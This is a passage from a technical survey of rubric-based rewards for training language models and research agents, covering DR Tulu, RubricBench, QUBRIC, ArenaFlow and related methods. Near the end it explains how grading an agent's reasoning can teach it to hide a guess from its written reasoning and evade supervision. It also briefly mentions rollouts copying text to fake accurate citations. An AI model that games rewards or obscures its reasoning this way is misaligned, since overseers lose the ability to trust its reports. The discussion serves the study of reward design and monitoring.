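The general rubric predicted which report experts would prefer no better than chance, partly because Lv and colleagues had kept only the two best reports for each question. Training on preferences raised agreement with the experts by only 5 points over GPT-5's rubrics, but the research model improved by almost 6 points more.

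Lv and colleagues argue that the rubric writer's 65.7% is close to the practical limit, because two experts agreed with each other on only 71.4% of pairs. But the labels are majority votes of three experts, which can be easier to predict than one expert's choice. The limit is 71.4% only if experts either always agree on a pair or split evenly. If each expert instead had an 83% chance of choosing the more popular report in every pair, two experts would still agree about 71% of the time, but always picking that report would match 92% of the majority votes. The rubric writer may therefore have much more room to improve than the paper suggests.

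### Reusing expert criteria

Many expert criteria apply the same idea to different cases. One HealthBench criterion might require a summary to preserve a patient's details, and another might penalize invented laboratory results. Both require the model to stay faithful to the evidence.

Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) use this overlap in *Health-SCORE* to turn HealthBench's criteria for health-data tasks into 29 reusable ones. They group the criteria automatically by embedding similarity and have experts correct the groups. Two experts checked 500 of the roughly 5,000 assignments and found 95% accurate. For a new prompt, a language model rates the relevance of each reusable criterion, and only the most relevant ones contribute to the reward. For example, a criterion about the structure of clinical notes doesn't apply to a question about a diagnosis.

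Yang and colleagues report that policies trained this way performed about as well as those trained on the physicians' own rubrics. The method lets the same expert work cover more prompts, but general criteria leave more to the judge's interpretation than criteria written for one prompt.

### Writing the question and the rubric together

The methods so far start with a prompt and work out what a good answer should contain. A good answer to a research question can depend on documents the rubric writer hasn't seen. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts with the documents and derives both the question and the rubric from them.

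Their program picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and divides it into narrower questions, keeping only those for which it finds supporting documents. It repeats this up to three levels deep, producing an evidence tree that averages about 55 questions. A language model then works upward from the narrowest questions, turning selected ones into criteria and combining them into one research question that asks for the same information. GPT-5.1 checked the results, revised 91.5% and discarded 7.9%, which left 9,064 questions with an average of seven criteria each.

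To isolate the effect of the tree, Zhu and colleagues kept the questions fixed and changed only how the rubrics were written. After 75 training steps, average scores on three research benchmarks were 67.1 with the full method, 65.6 with tree-based rubrics that no model had revised, 64.8 with rubrics written from the question alone, and 63.3 with rubrics written after a search. Surprisingly, rubrics written after a search did worse than those written from the question alone, but small differences between training runs may reflect chance.

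They also replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. Tree-based rubrics scored the original report higher 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for search-based ones. However, a policy trained on tree-based rubrics wrote the reports, so they may have contained more of the facts that such rubrics check.

The questions come from a collection of documents, so they may not resemble what users ask. Zhu and colleagues also warn that Wikipedia and published papers may not be enough for specialized clinical or legal research.

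### How closely synthetic rubrics match human ones

*RubricBench* tests whether a model can work out what matters from an instruction alone. Many of its answer pairs are difficult because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing either answer, so they couldn't tailor a rubric to the pair.

Judges and reward models without rubrics chose the better answer only 40–47% of the time, worse than guessing. Judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%. The gap between model-written and human rubrics was 27 percentage points, and giving models more computation to write rubrics did little to close it.

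Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that models mostly miss requirements that the instruction implies but doesn't state. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them.

They also compare model-written criteria directly with expert-written ones. Suppose an expert writes five criteria and a model writes eight. If the model's list covers three of the expert's criteria, its recall is 60%. If four of the model's criteria match nothing on the expert's list, its "hallucination rate" is 50%. That name can be misleading because the experts deliberately kept only essential requirements, so an unmatched criterion may still be sensible.

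The 27-point gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary requests, because the benchmark is weighted towards pairs that fool judges. The gap also applies to rubrics that models write from the instruction alone. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, models given a reference answer wrote rubrics that trained a policy about as well as clinicians' rubrics did. These results suggest that giving the model a good answer or relevant evidence helps more than asking it for a longer rubric.

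Two rubrics can use different criteria and still rank answers in the same order, and the order matters most in GRPO. *Rubricon* (2026) scores the same responses with generated and expert rubrics and calculates how well the two rankings agree.

### Questions that are too vague or too narrow

Even an expert would struggle to write a precise rubric for "explain machine learning", because good answers could cover completely different material. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should rewrite such questions before writing rubrics for them.

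A model asked only to make a question more specific may add a reference to a guideline or glossary that doesn't exist. The rubric then tends to test whether the policy refuses to answer, and if every rollout fails, GRPO gets no signal.

The method first has four strong models answer the original question and extracts the key points from their answers. It then builds a realistic scenario in which the policy has to work out one or two of those points. An invented example shows the difference:

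- **Original:** "How do doctors use bicarbonate to treat acidosis?"
- **Too narrow:** "What first dose does the 2023 Hartwell Acidosis Guideline recommend?" (No such guideline exists.)
- **Rewritten:** "A junior doctor calculates a bicarbonate deficit of 780 milliequivalents for a patient with severe acidosis and asks whether to replace all of it in the first four hours. In two or three sentences, what should a senior doctor advise, and why?"

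For the last question, a rubric can use precise criteria, such as "advises replacing only part of the deficit at first" and "explains that rapid correction can cause harm". A judge can check both without medical training, whereas "gives medically sound advice" would require the judge to decide what is medically sound. But if a precise criterion is wrong, the judge will enforce it just as readily.

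Zhang, Feng and colleagues rewrote questions from ShareGPT and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 of them. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard.

| Training after imitation | Difficult prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Verifier for instructions that code can check | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| Reward model with a length penalty | 71.4 | 42.3 |
| Rubrics for the original questions | 68.6 | 51.2 |
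| Rubrics for the rewritten questions | 76.5 | 58.9 |

Rubrics for the original questions brought no improvement, while the full method raised both scores. It also did better on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning, averaging 62.7, compared with 58.1 for the original questions and 56.4 before reinforcement learning. Those results come from single runs.

Skywork V2 reward models worked well in Yin and colleagues' set-up but badly for Zhang, Feng and colleagues, who started from a much larger model that had already learned from examples. That model's answers quickly grew too long, and without a length penalty its score on difficult prompts fell to 25.8.

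Rewriting also makes a question less open-ended, because it fixes the central part of the answer. That suits medical advice better than fiction, since a story about a lighthouse doesn't need one correct plot. Even so, training on rewritten questions improved creative writing in this experiment.

### Prompts on which every rollout scores the same

DAPO, the GRPO variant that Li and colleagues used, discards groups with identical rewards during training and samples other prompts to replace them. Generating the discarded rollouts still takes computation, so a developer can also filter prompts in advance. *QUBRIC* keeps a question only if the policy's pass rate before training is between 20% and 50%.

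When a prompt's pass rate is 50%, eight independent rollouts with right-or-wrong rewards all get the same reward less than 1% of the time. This rises to 17% at a pass rate of 20% and 66% at a pass rate of 95%. A prompt with a pass rate of 80% is at first as useful as one at 20%, but it will soon become too easy for the policy.

Pass rates are less informative with rubrics. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and every rollout meets the same two. The pass rate is 40%, but every reward is 0.4, so the advantages are all zero. Four rollouts with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have the same average but provide a signal because their rewards differ. A developer should look at the spread of rewards within a group as well as the average, although a large spread can also come from an inconsistent judge.

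Filtering can also remove useful prompts. If every rollout recommends the full 780 milliequivalents of bicarbonate, they all fail a gate on the dose and the filter drops the question, so the policy never learns to correct the mistake. The developer can first train the policy to imitate a safe answer, then return the prompt to reinforcement learning once some rollouts pass.

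## Agents that search, use tools and build long outputs

Imitation training before reinforcement learning matters even more for agents because they have to take a series of correctly formatted actions before there is an answer to score. A research agent asked how hospitals dose bicarbonate might run several searches, open a few papers, plan a structure and then write 2,000 words with citations, but it usually receives only one reward, at the end.

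### One score after many actions

Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, which becomes a bigger problem as rollouts grow longer. Suppose a rollout has 10,000 tokens, and the search query that found the most important trial takes up 20 of them. If the report later misquotes the trial and scores below the group's average, the update makes the good query less likely along with the misquotation. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve the credit or blame.

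The judge may also have less information than the agent. If an agent cites a paper that the judge has never seen, a judge that reads only the question and the answer cannot check what the paper reports.

Luck also adds noise to the reward. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, sent the same 100 queries to Google twice. The two top-ten lists shared 7.7 results on average when the searches were a short time apart, and 6.0 when they were a week apart. They also ran GPT-4.1 twice with the same search tools, and its final answers differed on 29% of 300 short questions. Some of the reward differences within a GRPO group will therefore reflect which pages each rollout happened to find.

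### How DR Tulu works

DR Tulu is a research agent that Shao and colleagues built from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At each step it takes one of four actions:

- **think:** write out reasoning about what to do next
- **tool:** search the web, open a page or search scientific papers
- **answer:** write the final response, which ends the rollout
- **cite:** mark a claim in the answer with the identifier of the snippet that supports it

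A program adds the result of each action, including any text a tool returns, to the context, and the model then chooses its next action. The training update skips the tools' text because the model didn't write it.

Training began with imitation of example rollouts. GPT-5 produced most of the 16,000 rollouts, which covered both questions that need a long report and questions with a short, known answer. The researchers discarded rollouts with formatting errors and, for the short-answer questions, those with the wrong answer.

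The agent then trained with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers, including 4,000 from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset. The final run used eight rollouts per question and took 4,000 steps over 70 days on 16 GPUs. More GPUs would not have made it faster, because the search services limited how many requests the agent could send.

### Criteria from searches and rollouts

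Before training, a program searches the web or scientific papers for each question, and a language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents it finds. These criteria stay in use throughout training. (The questions from Gunjal and colleagues keep their original rubrics.)

At every training step, GPT-4.1 also reads all eight rollouts for a question, including their search results, and writes one to five new criteria, or none if the existing ones are sufficient. Positive criteria describe strengths or relevant facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative ones describe faults. For example, a negative criterion can penalize rollouts that copy passages word for word to make their citations look accurate.

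A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. It is given only the question, the final answer and the criterion, so the criterion has to contain the facts needed to check the answer. The judge could give credit for an invented dose if the criterion is "Discusses the dose used in trials", but not if the criterion states the dose. Shao and colleagues found that 22% of criteria written without a search asserted a specific fact, compared with 56% of those written from search results and 52% of those written from rollouts.

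To keep the list short, a program computes the standard deviation of each added criterion's scores across the rollouts. It deletes criteria with a standard deviation of zero and keeps up to five of the others, choosing those with the highest standard deviations. The table shows how this would work for a question about bicarbonate.

| Added criterion | Scores of the eight rollouts | Standard deviation |
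|---|---|---|
| Compares two hospital guidelines | four 1s, four 0s | 0.50 |
| Reports a trial that one rollout found | one 1, seven 0s | 0.33 |
| Explains the formula | four 1s, four 0.5s | 0.25 |
| Warns about rapid correction | eight 1s | 0 |
| Explains why two trials disagree | eight 0s | 0 |

The last two criteria disappear. Dropping the warning criterion makes little difference at first, since it no longer separates the answers, but the policy can later stop giving the warning without penalty unless another criterion covers it. The last criterion describes something the policy still has to learn, and RARE, the method that replaces saturated criteria, would have kept it. Ranking by standard deviation also favors criteria that the judge applies inconsistently. If the judge's verdicts on a vague criterion are close to random, about half the rollouts will pass and the criterion will go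 to the top of the list.

In a small experiment, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The starting rubric required only that the survey mention the first paper on the subject. The model sometimes responded with Python code, which this rubric didn't penalize. Evolving rubrics added criteria that penalized irrelevant code, and fewer answers contained it.

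### Rewarding citations

A separate reward covers citations. A language model splits the answer into claims and checks the snippets cited for each one. A claim gets a recall score r of 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and a precision score p of 1 if the snippets are relevant and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation gets r = 1 if it doesn't need one and r = 0 if it does, with p = 1 either way. The two scores combine as

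f = 2rp / (r + p)

with f set to zero when both scores are zero. The citation reward is

0.6 × average f + 0.4 × share of cited identifiers that exist

Suppose an answer about bicarbonate makes four claims. A snippet fully supports the first (f = 1) and partly supports the second (f = 0.67). The third needs a citation and has none (f = 0), and the fourth is common knowledge (f = 1). The average is 0.67, so if both cited snippets exist, the reward is 0.80. The formula doesn't account for whether the snippets come from reliable sources.

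On ScholarQA-CS2, a test of scientific literature reviews, citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 during reinforcement learning, and recall from 51.6 to 71.6. The citation reward's contribution is less clear. Shao and colleagues turned it off after 650 steps, because it had stopped rising and its many model calls slowed training. When they compared continuing to step 1,300 with and without the reward, average benchmark scores were 60.6 with it and 61.2 without. In the main run, however, citation quality later fell, and the researchers turned the reward back on at step 3,350. The comparison ended too early to show whether the reward can be left out of a long run.

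Two simpler rewards cover formatting and the number of searches. The search reward reaches its maximum at three searches, so the policy can't keep earning points by searching more.

### Results on long answers

Shao and colleagues tested the agent on HealthBench, ScholarQA-CS2 and two other research benchmarks. Half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score is for citations, and the other open research agents cite nothing, so they get zero for that half. The last column below shows the averages without the citation scores.

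| System | Average of four benchmarks | Without citation scores |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B | 14.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's tools, no further training | 31.9 | 34.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30B | 50.0 | 61.6 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 67.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 64.9 | 68.4 |

(The four scores for DR Tulu after imitation actually average 54.5, slightly more than the paper's 53.9.)

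Reinforcement learning improved DR Tulu on all four benchmarks, by between 6 and 16 points. Its 15.6-point lead over Tongyi DeepResearch shrinks to 5.8 points without citations. Tongyi DeepResearch scores higher than the version of DR Tulu trained only by imitation. The comparison with OpenAI's system is less exact because the researchers ran it on only 100 questions from each of two benchmarks to save money.

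Search-R1 was trained mainly on questions with short, checkable answers, which may explain its low score. But Tongyi DeepResearch's training also focused on short answers, and it scored much higher, so model size and other differences must matter too. In a cleaner test, Shao and colleagues removed the long reports from the imitation-stage examples and kept the short answers, and scores fell substantially on all the long-answer benchmarks. Skills seem to transfer better from long answers to short ones. Reinforcement learning on long answers alone raised DR Tulu's average on three short-answer tests from 58.0 to 61.3.

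### What DR Tulu's gains depend on

To compare kinds of rubric, the researchers trained an earlier version of the model for 500 steps with fixed criteria. Its score rose from 54.7 to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, to 55.6 with rubrics written without a search, and to 56.7 with rubrics written after a search. The runs trained only on scientific questions, and nearly all of the improvement came on ScholarQA-CS2.

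The advantage of searching first is small, and Zhu and colleagues found the reverse in their *DEEPRUBRIC* experiment. Differences between training runs could explain either result.

Adding the evolving criteria raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gain grew as training went on. When Tian and colleagues adapted the method to video scripts, it did worse than fixed rubrics. Evolving criteria may help more when rollouts uncover facts missing from the original rubric, which happens less often in fiction.

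The method doesn't require a strong judge. When the original Qwen3-8B both wrote the criteria and graded the answers, the agent scored 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 with the GPT-4.1 models. However, about half of the final improvement came after that point, and the researchers didn't continue the run with the weaker judge. Its errors could have mattered more in a longer run.

The imitation stage made a larger difference. A run that skipped it improved greatly on the untrained model but still did worse than one that began by imitating just 5% of the examples. Yet the run without imitation earned the higher training reward, so a developer who picked the starting model by that measure would have chosen wrongly. Shao and colleagues suggest that when all the rollouts are poor, the judge may choose between them by superficial features.

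### Tracing a fault to the code that caused it

DR Tulu's rubric can identify what is wrong with a report, but the update applies one advantage to the whole rollout. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* also uses the judge's findings to decide which tokens to change most. It trains the 124-billion-parameter Ling-3.0-Flash to write complete interactive web pages, which can exceed 30,000 tokens.

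The reward has several gates. A page that lacks the required format or has serious errors in its source code gets 0. A page that passes those checks but wouldn't run properly gets 0.1. Any other page gets

reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P)

where P is the sum of penalties for unmet requirements, capped just below 1. Each penalty depends on the type of requirement and the severity of the fault.

| Type of requirement | Missing | Unusable | Minor fault |
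|---|---|---|---|
| Main feature | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Correct rule or calculation | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Visible output or presentation | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Suppose a parent asks for a page that calculates a child's paracetamol dose and keeps a log of doses given. A page without the log loses 0.35 and scores 0.72, while a page with the log but the wrong dose formula loses 0.12 and scores 0.90. A dose calculator would need a separate pass/fail check on the formula, though these penalties may suit games and charts.

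The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, quotes the code behind each fault. A program finds the quotation in the page, then uses function calls and shared variables to find related code. It converts these locations into token positions and assigns weights that multiply the rollout's advantage:

| | Faulty code | Related code | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout below the group's average | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
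| Rollout at or above the average | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

If the page with the wrong formula has an advantage of −0.8, the formula's tokens get an advantage of −2.4 and unrelated tokens get −0.8. If the page instead has an advantage of 0.8 because every other page in the group is worse, the formula's tokens get 0.8 and the rest of the page gets 0.96. The update still makes the wrong formula more likely, but reinforces it less than it reinforces the working code.

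The researchers tested whether penalizing faulty code in every rollout works better by comparing pass rates on MiniAppBench, a test of interactive web pages.

| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.85% |
| Reward of 1 if the page meets every requirement, otherwise 0 | 27.00% |
| Gated reward | 33.00% |
| Gated reward, faulty code always penalized | 37.00% |
| Gated reward, weights from the table above | 41.25% |

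The all-or-nothing reward barely helped, probably because most pages failed at least one requirement and received the same reward. Adding token weights to the gated reward gained another 8.25 points. The paper suggests that always penalizing faults worked less well because the penalty can override the comparison between rollouts.

The results don't show how much of the gain came from locating the faults correctly. The weights also make below-average pages count for more in training, because their tokens can get up to three times the usual weight, compared with at most 1.2 times for tokens in better pages. A run that applied the same weights to randomly chosen code would separate the two effects. Each pass rate is an average over eight evaluations of the model, which reduces noise from testing but not variation between training runs.

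The judge reads the code without opening the page in a browser, so the reward for a working page depends on whether the judge predicts that it will run. Benchmarks that score the pages in other ways also show an overall gain. On ArtifactsBench, the score rose from 71.71 after imitation to 76.19. But on MiniAppBench, the pass rate fell in one of the six categories, practical tools, where it dropped from 31.58% to 24.14%.

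### Giving extra credit to decisive steps

For a travel or research agent, a judge can identify which steps made one rollout better than another, even though there is no faulty function to point to. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds this step-level feedback to the seeded knockout tournament from ArenaRL. In each match, the judge names the winner and lists the steps that contributed most to the win, such as a search that showed whether a hotel fits the budget.

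Steps that help in later rounds count for more, because the opponents there are stronger. In a tournament with D rounds, round m gets a weight proportional to e^(ηm/D), where η controls how quickly the weights rise. A step's credit is the sum of the weights of the rounds in which the judge named it, divided by the highest sum of any step in the rollout. The final advantage is

step advantage = A + max(A, 0) × credit

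where A is the whole rollout's advantage. With 16 rollouts there are four rounds, and the winner's A is 1.63. If η is 1, the round weights are 0.17, 0.21, 0.27 and 0.35. Suppose the judge named a hotel search in the first two rounds and a route check in the last two. The route check has the highest sum, so its credit is 1 and its advantage 3.25. The hotel search has a credit of 0.61 and an advantage of 2.61. All other steps stay at 1.63.

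Rollouts with a negative advantage get no adjustment, so their good steps receive the same penalty as their bad ones. The web-page method, by contrast, puts its largest weights on faults in below-average rollouts. Both methods avoid giving extra reinforcement to code or steps that the judge rates as bad.

ArenaFlow also has the judge turn successful strategies into short written instructions, or skills. One skill for road trips is to look up each attraction by its full official name and list its exact distance to the hotel. The system adds the three most suitable skills to the agent's prompt. A skill's rating rises when the judge finds that the agent used it in decisive steps, and the system stops using any skill whose rating is still negative after five evaluations.

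| Version | Win rate on travel planning |
|---|---|
| ArenaRL | 35.9% |
| ArenaFlow without skills | 41.2% |
| ArenaFlow without step credit | 48.6% |
| ArenaFlow without extra weight for later rounds | 51.1% |
| ArenaFlow | 55.4% |

Step credit added 5 to 7 points, depending on whether the agent also had skills. Skills added 13 to 14 points, but some of that may come from having useful advice in the prompt rather than from better training. Both ArenaFlow and ArenaRL started without imitation training in these runs. On research tasks, ArenaFlow scored 69.1% and ArenaRL 54.7%. ArenaRL scored higher in its original experiments. Against those scores, ArenaFlow would lead by 13.6 points on travel tasks and 4.8 on research tasks.

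Human annotators checked the judge's choice of decisive steps in 200 comparisons, and the judge's choices matched theirs fairly well (an F1 score of 79.5 out of 100). This agreement makes the choices plausible, but proving that the steps caused the wins would require repeating rollouts with a step changed.

The skills could also reveal the judge's preferences to the agent, since Qwen3-Max wrote them during training and gave half of the final verdicts. On another research benchmark, which Gemini 2.5 Pro graded, ArenaFlow still beat ArenaRL by 43.2 to 37.6, so Qwen3-Max's preferences are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The extra feedback added only six minutes to a training time of 76 minutes in the paper's comparison.

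### Whether the judge should read the reasoning

The judge has to see more than the final answer to name decisive steps. In ArenaRL, it also reads the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Zhang and colleagues argue that the reward then reinforces sound reasoning instead of surface features of the answer. A judge might notice that an agent never looked up the train times in its plan. But the paper doesn't list tool results among the judge's inputs, so the judge can see that the agent searched for a ticket price but not whether it reported that price correctly.

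The ArenaFlow experiments give some indication of how much this access helps. Three of the baselines used the same base model and judge:

| Method | What the judge does | Travel | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Scores each final answer separately | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| Pref-GRPO | Compares every pair of final answers | 32.2% | 47.3% |
| ArenaRL | Compares answers, reasoning and tool calls in a tournament | 35.9% | 54.7% |

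Most of the improvement appears when the judge compares answers without seeing any reasoning. Letting the judge read the reasoning too adds less, although ArenaRL was at a disadvantage because the other two methods began with imitation. These results help separate the effect of comparing answers from that of reading the reasoning, which the original ArenaRL experiments could not do.

OpenAI takes the opposite approach and does not show its graders the agent's reasoning, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026). The main argument for this is that training changes whatever affects the reward. Suppose an agent writes in its reasoning, "I couldn't open the trial, so I'll guess the dose." If the grader reads this and lowers the score, training can teach the agent either to stop guessing or to guess without writing it down. The second change would make the agent harder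 to supervise, because a developer who reads its reasoning would no longer see that it had guessed.

A judge that cannot see the reasoning may reward a dose the model guessed if it happens to look reasonable. Hiding the reasoning also does not guarantee that it stays honest, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, and training on one can change the other.

The judge could instead see the tool calls and their results. That would reveal that the agent never opened the trial, and the policy can't hide a missing tool call by rewording its reasoning. A separate monitor could read the reasoning and alert the developer without affecting the reward. DR Tulu partly separates the reasoning from the reward. Its judge sees only the final answer, but the model that writes new criteria sees the whole rollout, so the reasoning can still influence the reward indirectly.

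### Fixed pipelines, single agents and critics

In a fixed pipeline, the developer decides the order of the work in advance, for example one round of searches, then an outline, then a draft of each section. A trained agent such as DR Tulu chooses the order itself.

Letting a model choose its own searches can lower its scores if it hasn't been trained to do so. When Shao and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3-8B the top ten results of a single search, it averaged 36.5 on the four benchmarks. When the same model used DR Tulu's tools and chose its own searches, it averaged 31.9, even though it earned some credit for citations. Excluding citation scores, the averages were 46.7 and 34.5. After imitation and reinforcement learning, the model with tools outscored the single-search version.

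WebThinker, an open agent with 32 billion parameters, has a normal mode and a report-writing pipeline. The pipeline raised its average score from 28.9 to 50.2 without any change to the model. On ScholarQA-CS2, the pipeline's answers were 48 times as long as those from normal mode, while the number of tool calls rose only from 6.9 to 8.2, so much of the benefit may come simply from making the model write a full report.

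Pipelines work best on the task their developers built them for. Ai2 ScholarQA, a pipeline for scientific literature that runs on Claude Sonnet, scored 87.7 on ScholarQA-CS2, almost the same as DR Tulu's 88.3, and its citations were better. On HealthBench it scored only 32.0, compared with 52.8 for DR Tulu. It also can't follow an instruction to give a short answer. When asked to name two scientists in fewer than ten words, it wrote two full sentences with references.

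Other designs add a critic that reviews each draft, or divide the work among several agents. Shao and colleagues compare complete systems, but they don't test the same agent with and without a critic. A fair test would also give the agent without a critic the same amount of computation, for instance by letting it write a second draft, because a second attempt could help even without criticism. A critic built from the same model as the writer may also miss the same errors.

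### Research papers judged by experts

Research papers are among the hardest long outputs to grade, because a paper can contain working code and complete experiments without answering its question well. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

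Two cases are too few to estimate how often such agents succeed, and researchers may be especially critical of a rival answer to their own question. But they know that question better than almost any other reviewer, and far better than a language model writing a rubric from search results. A reward for completing the engineering would have counted both attempts as successes.
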